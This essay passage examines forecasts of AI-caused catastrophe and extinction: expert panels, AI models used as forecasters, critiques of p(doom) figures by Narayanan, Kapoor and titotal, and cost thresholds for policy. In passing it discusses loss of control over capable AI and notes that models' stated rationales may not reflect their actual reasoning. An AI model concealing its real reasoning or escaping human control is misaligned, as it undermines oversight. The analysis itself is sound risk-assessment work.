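In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute says rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but a catastrophe by 2030 is more than 12 times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

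None of these is a probability of extinction. In the tournament, the experts' medians implied about a 25% chance of extinction if AI killed a tenth of humanity. If the new panel agreed with them, its 5% by 2100 would imply about a 1.25% chance of extinction. This conversion is rough because the two groups contain different people.

In their written reasons, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his premises disagreed about much the same thing.

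The experts' other forecasts show how much depends on that step. They gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage (superforecasters gave 70%). Every global catastrophe would also be such an event, so the 2% implies that only about 3% of futures with such an event also include a global catastrophe by 2050. An expert who expected people to learn less from early disasters would have to raise the 2%.

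Some of the disagreement is about what counts as caused by AI. Panelists who attributed most of the total risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers would remain serious on their own. Two people could therefore expect the same disasters and still give different probabilities that AI would cause one. The panelists' written reasons make the medians easier to interpret, though they don't include a probability for each step.

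The institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that reality was closest to each scenario for AI progress. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In earlier reports, the institute mistakenly described these figures as the chances that experts gave each scenario. Someone certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if she is equally certain that another scenario will get the most votes. Readers pointed out the error in late 2025, and the institute corrected its wording.

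The correction matters for the ninth wave because combining the slow and rapid forecasts into an overall risk requires a probability for each scenario, and a predicted share of votes isn't a probability.

### Four AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project with AI forecasters that Harford mentioned. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading AI models research each question separately on the web every week. Each then submits a probability, a short rationale and its main sources.

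At launch, the institute used four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. It chose the highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. It publishes each model's forecasts as well as the median.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. The median probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the median was 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. These are about twice the expert panel's figures of 4.2% and 10%.

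The models' long-range figures for AI are more than twice the experts' overall figures, but fairly close to the experts' figures for rapid AI progress, which are 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The difference may therefore come mainly from the models forecasting faster progress. The yearly risk also varies more in the models' forecasts. Their medians imply about 0.11% a year until 2030, 0.29% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.14% for the rest of the century, while the experts' yearly risk stays between about 0.06% and 0.09% throughout.

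For 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two averaged 6%, and since neither exceeds 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agreed, while Opus 5 gave a much lower answer.

This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters would be. OpenAI made two of the models and Anthropic the other two, and models from the same company probably share much of their training. All four can also find the same web pages, including surveys and expert forecasts like those above. If they rely on those surveys and forecasts, their medians partly repeat the experts' opinions. Readers can check the listed sources for this, an advantage over a survey.

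The rationale is harder to use as a derivation, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its number. In the 2023 survey, 61% of AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. People also invent reasons for numbers they have already chosen, as Robins worried he had. In either case, a reader can still test whether the stated reasons support the number.

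AIRO's headline figures are easy to mistake for probabilities of extinction, partly because of the institute's own launch post. The post presents Dario Amodei's 25% chance of things going very badly as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades, then contrasts it with the experts' 0.3% and 2%, which are chances that a tenth of humanity dies. The tournament's medians imply an 18% to 25% chance of extinction after a catastrophe of that size. At that rate, AIRO's 12.3% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 would correspond to an extinction risk of roughly 2% to 3%. AIRO forecasts disempowerment as a separate question, so anyone who wants a p(doom) from its forecasts would have to combine several answers and correct for the overlap.

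The institute also has the models forecast how the risk depends on AI capability. Each model first predicts the highest score on the Epoch index six months later. The median prediction for March 2027 was 176. The model then estimates the risk again, assuming the score is at the 75th percentile of its forecast, a level with a 25% predicted chance of being exceeded. The estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 then rose by a factor of 1.42, which would bring 0.47% to about 0.67%.

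### The case for trusting the models

The institute's main argument for AI forecasters is their accuracy. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. But he says the best are usually specialized systems from forecasting start-ups, with general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. AIRO uses general models with search tools, so its forecasts may be slightly less accurate than those of the best systems.

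Accuracy on short-range questions is also weak evidence of accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100. In the tournament, it gave almost no basis for choosing between forecasters' extinction estimates, and nobody knows whether the same is true of AI models.

Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. So there is less reason to trust the factor of 1.42 than the 0.47%.

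Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show that better AI causes the extra risk. A high score in March 2027 might be a sign that companies are racing each other and cutting back on safety tests. The risk would then be higher in worlds with high scores, but holding the scores down wouldn't necessarily remove the extra risk. Alexander describes how the institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Unlike with real history, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

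The models have a worse record on AI than on other subjects. According to Alexander, both top human forecasters and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Researchers had been even further off. In a newer round of the AI Impacts survey, run in December 2024, the median estimate of over 1,000 respondents for when AI would solve one was about 2054.

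Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked other forecasts, including his own for the expert panel:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
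| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster did worse. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies overestimated it slightly. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Their mistakes were mainly about what AI can do, and a catastrophe also depends on what happens when people use it.

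These errors are a reason to give more weight to the expert panel's rapid scenario, but by the experts' own estimates, this can raise the risk only so much. Even if rapid progress were certain, their median probability of a tenth of humanity dying by 2050 would be 5%. Hubinger put extinction, a far more extreme event, at more than 10% by 2036. Faster AI progress therefore can't explain most of the gap between him and the median expert. They must also disagree about whether people can keep control of very capable AI, or about how deadly a failure would be.

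AIRO also covers periods as short as six months and smaller disasters, such as incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so it will build up its own record. That record will be much less informative about the largest catastrophes. A decade without one would be 99.9% likely if the true risk were 0.01% a year, and still 90% likely if it were 1% a year.

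## Narayanan and Kapoor's standard for numbers used in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability of extinction must meet a higher standard when it informs policy than when a forecaster shares it with friends. A government that restricts AI because of a 3% chance of extinction takes money and freedom from people who may find the figure absurd. Officials owe the public reasons, so a forecaster whose number they rely on must be able to justify it, which someone giving odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to do. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't restrict people based on a contested belief that a reasonable person could reject.

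Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification is strongest when a policy imposes a heavy and uneven burden. Their example is a limit on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Most of the burden would fall on the people and companies that benefit from such models, in order to reduce a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind if academics or companies use p(doom) among themselves.

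### Past cases, theory and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to persuade a skeptic to accept a probability: counting similar cases, deriving the probability from a theory, and asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

Counting past cases works well for car insurance, where estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer compares. Comparable cases are harder to choose in politics. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

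Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would need, which often assume that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these estimates much less reliable than the asteroid work, and the estimates don't cover loss of control.

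That leaves judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of what happens once powerful AI exists.

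This is a fair description of the final numbers, but it fits the separate steps less well, because a staged estimate can use all three methods. Carlsmith, for instance, based his timelines partly on research on AI progress. A government could accept his evidence on one premise while rejecting his judgment on another.

### Whether a track record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record does not excuse a forecaster from giving reasons. They point out that nobody would expect an alien landing just because someone who predicts elections well had predicted one. They also argue that no record could show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

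Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F reports them exactly. G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that, which is about one event in a hundred. For F to have a 95% chance of scoring better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which averages squared errors.

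Those totals depend on the setup. Most of the noise arises because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. If all the events have true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 are enough, since G then expects ten of them to happen and F expects five. Someone who gives 1% to things that practically never happen is even easier to catch. If the 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 independent events happened.

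So we can detect when forecasters exaggerate small risks if we can observe many of those risks, but we can't check whether a forecaster who is careful about bank failures and freak storms is equally careful about extinction. The alien example illustrates this better than the trillion forecasts do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the errors to be mostly upward. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear existential risks may be more likely to take up forecasting. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can signal commitment. They also argue that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. In a footnote, they say more exactly that the best answer under such a rule is the mean of the range. As Bates's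 readers pointed out, the mean is also the right probability to use in a decision, so this incentive doesn't inflate the estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. This may settle who has to argue first, but a government that corrects for errors in only one direction will end up with a biased number.

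### Why 1% and 0.01% lead to different policies

To many officials, 1% and 0.01% both sound low. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. But with eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. They say that at 1%, governments should increase spending on AI risk by orders of magnitude and consider stopping AI development. If the calculation includes everyone who might ever be born, even a minute probability can outweigh all other concerns, as in Pascal's wager, where a tiny chance of infinite reward is supposed to justify belief in God. Choosing 1% rather than 0.01% would therefore change policy enormously, and nobody can justify either number.

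The philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, criticizes the related shortcut of arguing that a claim surely has a 1% chance of being true, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are vast. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he was discussing the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon drop and stay low for perhaps a million years, which would make surviving this century extraordinarily valuable. Thorstad replies that anyone can invent scenarios with vast stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. The probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios can't add up to more than 100%, so most of them must be far below 1%.

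Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticized, replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade people who think the true figure is negligible. He also thought the carols were far less credible than the claim they were meant to parody. Either way, people can't assume a 1% chance just because a possibility is frightening.

### What they have said since

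In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, and adopting policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor described a median outcome in which AI transforms the economy over decades while people and organizations stay in control. They did not try to quantify probabilities. They warned that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and asked governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience. But calling an outcome the median is itself a claim about probability, and it leaves open how bad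 the worst tenth of outcomes would be.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organization, STABL. They sort responses to AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, clinical trials and the habits of organizations. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics neglect the bottlenecks, while people who defend existing institutions neglect the technology's power. They want to take both seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they call resilience the most neglected defense and treat alignment as only one part of managing the risks.

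Narayanan and Kapoor still give no probability of extinction, but they now plan to measure progress toward AI that automates AI research, the step that Hubinger said was going faster than expected. They think AI is improving much more on tasks with easily checked results than on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues will repeat the tests with newer models. A series of accepted papers would count against Newport's view that AI can't build much better AI.

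### Acting without a number

A government has to make decisions about AI whether or not anyone gives it a probability, and its decisions will make sense only for some range of risks. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) applies this argument to the wording of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They want policies to suit a range of estimates, and Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, asks which range. They also say restrictions would increase the risk, and she asks by how much. Words like "negligible" also express probabilities, but readers interpret them differently.

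Other people can also check a stated number. Hickman imagines someone who puts extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The person thinks such an attack is 1% likely. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's total. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it helps her case, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "negligible," "worrying" and "unlikely."

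Her main example of a useful forecast concerns Russia's invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while commentators were still disagreeing in words rather than numbers. The invasion settled that question within months, but critics can hold extinction forecasters to account only for their consistency and their predictions about earlier steps.

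One reader of the 2024 essay accepted its case against the estimates but objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The reader wanted policies that also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Scott Alexander had already named the extreme version of this mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), where he described it as arguing that because we have no idea what AI will do, it will be fine. Alexander put the risk at 33%, so he expected things to go well, but he considered the argument bad regardless of the outcome.

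Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for unknown dangers, but their test for policies has a similar effect to setting the risk at zero. A policy passes if it is worth having even when the risk is negligible, and a government that put the risk at zero would adopt it too. A policy that is worth having only when the risk is substantial fails, and the same government would also reject it. Refusing to give a number therefore isn't neutral between someone who says 0.01% and someone who says 10%.

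The appeal to liberty also conflicts with the claims of people who might die because of a company's AI. Like the passengers in Häggström's taxi, they have not agreed to the risk, and they could reasonably reject the belief that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a state needs stronger grounds to restrict people than to leave them alone, as a court needs stronger grounds to convict than to acquit. This is a serious argument about how sure a government must be before it acts, but the government would still need to estimate the danger.

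### titotal's eight reasons

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, shares the distrust of these numbers and explains why they spread over so many orders of magnitude. Every such estimate contains some made-up numbers, and relevant data help less than we might hope. For example, researchers compiled over 13,000 terrorist attacks from a 50-year period and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks were that deadly. Extending it to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this seriously, because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation needs another seven. A very slight bend in the trend line could make the answer 1,000 times lower. There are far fewer deaths from AI, and they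 involve current systems instead of the ones people fear.

Guesses about probabilities also lack a natural lower limit above zero. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still be sure that it lies between about ten thousand and a billion, which limits how wrong their guess can be. A guess at the chance of extinction could be too high by any factor.

Trying to be modest can make an estimate worse. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and gives a 5% chance that Yellowstone has an enormous eruption within 50 years, because anything lower feels overconfident to him. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is about 700 times lower.

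The remaining reasons are anchoring on numbers the question suggests, errors that compound when people multiply the probabilities of several steps, groupthink, and ordinary biases. Groupthink can start when one respected person gives a rough estimate of 5% and others adopt it until it looks like a consensus. Among the ordinary biases, seeing a disaster in a film can make it seem more likely, while expecting tomorrow to resemble today can make it seem less likely.

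titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. Since some of the eight reasons push estimates up and others push them down, they explain the spread better than they show that a typical estimate is too high. The terrorism example also has a virtue that a bare guess lacks: a reader can see which assumption would change the answer a thousandfold.

### Better and worse methods

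Narayanan and Kapoor put all judgment in one category, but some ways of collecting it are better than others. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed over 60 sources that estimate existential risks. About 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on AI was in this group. Beard, Rowe and Fox also graded ten methods informally, six of which are in the table.

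| Method | Rigor | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgment | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Structured expert discussion | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

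Hubinger's figure belongs in the first row and the AI Impacts survey in the second. For AI in particular, Beard and colleagues recommended structured discussion, in which experts see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The 2022 tournament and the expert study by Saeri and colleagues later used this method. Nobody has a large scientific model of AI takeover to adapt, whereas climate researchers can adapt their existing models.

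Using a model doesn't guarantee agreement either. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that influenza research starts a pandemic, multiplying the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure. Their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

Seth Baum, who had helped draw a fault tree for superintelligence, replied in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He notes that many of the reviewed estimates give the chance of an event such as nuclear war, but not the chance that it would end civilization. An existential probability needs both, and the second requires research on how survivors would cope. Baum also notes that the methods graded highest for quality are the hardest to use. He thinks people should consider whether they need a probability at all. It is important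 when it could change a decision, but an action that reduces a risk without any downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He adds that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

Beard and colleagues had complained that researchers often omit their reasoning and uncertainty, although including them takes little effort. They think researchers do this to protect their reputations, since showing their reasoning gives critics something to attack and admitting uncertainty makes an estimate look less credible.

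### Intervals instead of points

Someone who finds "3%" falsely precise can instead give an imprecise probability, such as "between 0.2% and 10%." They regard every value in the interval as compatible with the evidence and decline to pick one. Bates's simulation also used ranges, but it treated some values as more common than others and so could average them. Someone who gives an imprecise probability doesn't claim to know how likely the different values are.

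Beard and colleagues describe a related method, proposed by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, that can leave some of the probability uncommitted. For example, the evidence that humans adapt well might support a 30% probability that we survive the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that we don't, with the other 60% uncommitted. On a natural reading, the probability of extinction then lies anywhere from 10% to 70%. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, handles the same problem in words, using one set of terms for how likely a result is and another for how confident its authors are.

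An interval reflects weak evidence better than a single number does, but somebody still has to choose its ends, and 0.2% is no easier to derive than 3%. Depending on the decision, the interval may also be too wide to be useful.

### How high the risk must be

A government can start with a policy and work out the lowest risk at which it pays. Suppose a policy costs C and removes a share r of the risk, and that extinction would be a loss of L. The policy pays if p × r × L is greater than C, so the threshold is:

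p* = C / (r × L)

Suppose a country of 60 million people spends up to $5 million to prevent one death. If it counts only its present citizens, L is $300 trillion. It is considering two policies that would run until 2100. Their costs and effects are invented, and the calculation ignores discounting.

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety tests | $15 billion | 5% | 0.1% |
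| A long pause in AI development | $3 trillion | 50% | 2% |

Someone whose interval runs from 0.2% to 10% should support the tests, because the whole interval is above the 0.1% threshold. The pause's 2% threshold falls inside the interval, so the person needs more evidence or another rule to decide on the pause. Guarding against the worst case favors the pause, while Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof counts against it. Similarly, the tournament's median superforecaster (0.38%) and median expert (3%) could agree on the tests without settling their dispute, but would disagree about the pause.

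The threshold depends on what the government counts. If it valued all eight billion lives equally, the threshold for the pause would fall from 2% to 0.015%. The calculation should also include the benefits of AI. Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for much faster growth. A planner with a realistic aversion to risk may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all unless the risk can be reduced to zero. Enough wealth can outweigh the chance of extinction only if well-being can rise without limit as people get richer.

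The hardest input to estimate may be r, the effect of the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to increase existential risk. If they are right, r is negative and the pause is not worthwhile at any value of p. Another reader of their essay found it unclear how a p(doom) accounts for the precautions that people take. If we were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection program. The p in the formula therefore has to be the risk without the policy. That risk is hard to define for AI because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

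The policies that Narayanan and Kapoor accept would be justified even if the risk were zero. To require the tests as well, the government in the example would have to justify only the claim that the risk is above 0.1%, which is much easier to defend than a point estimate of 3%. Some of the superforecasters who gave the lowest figures would still reject that claim, and the government should explain to them which premises it thinks they have judged too optimistically.
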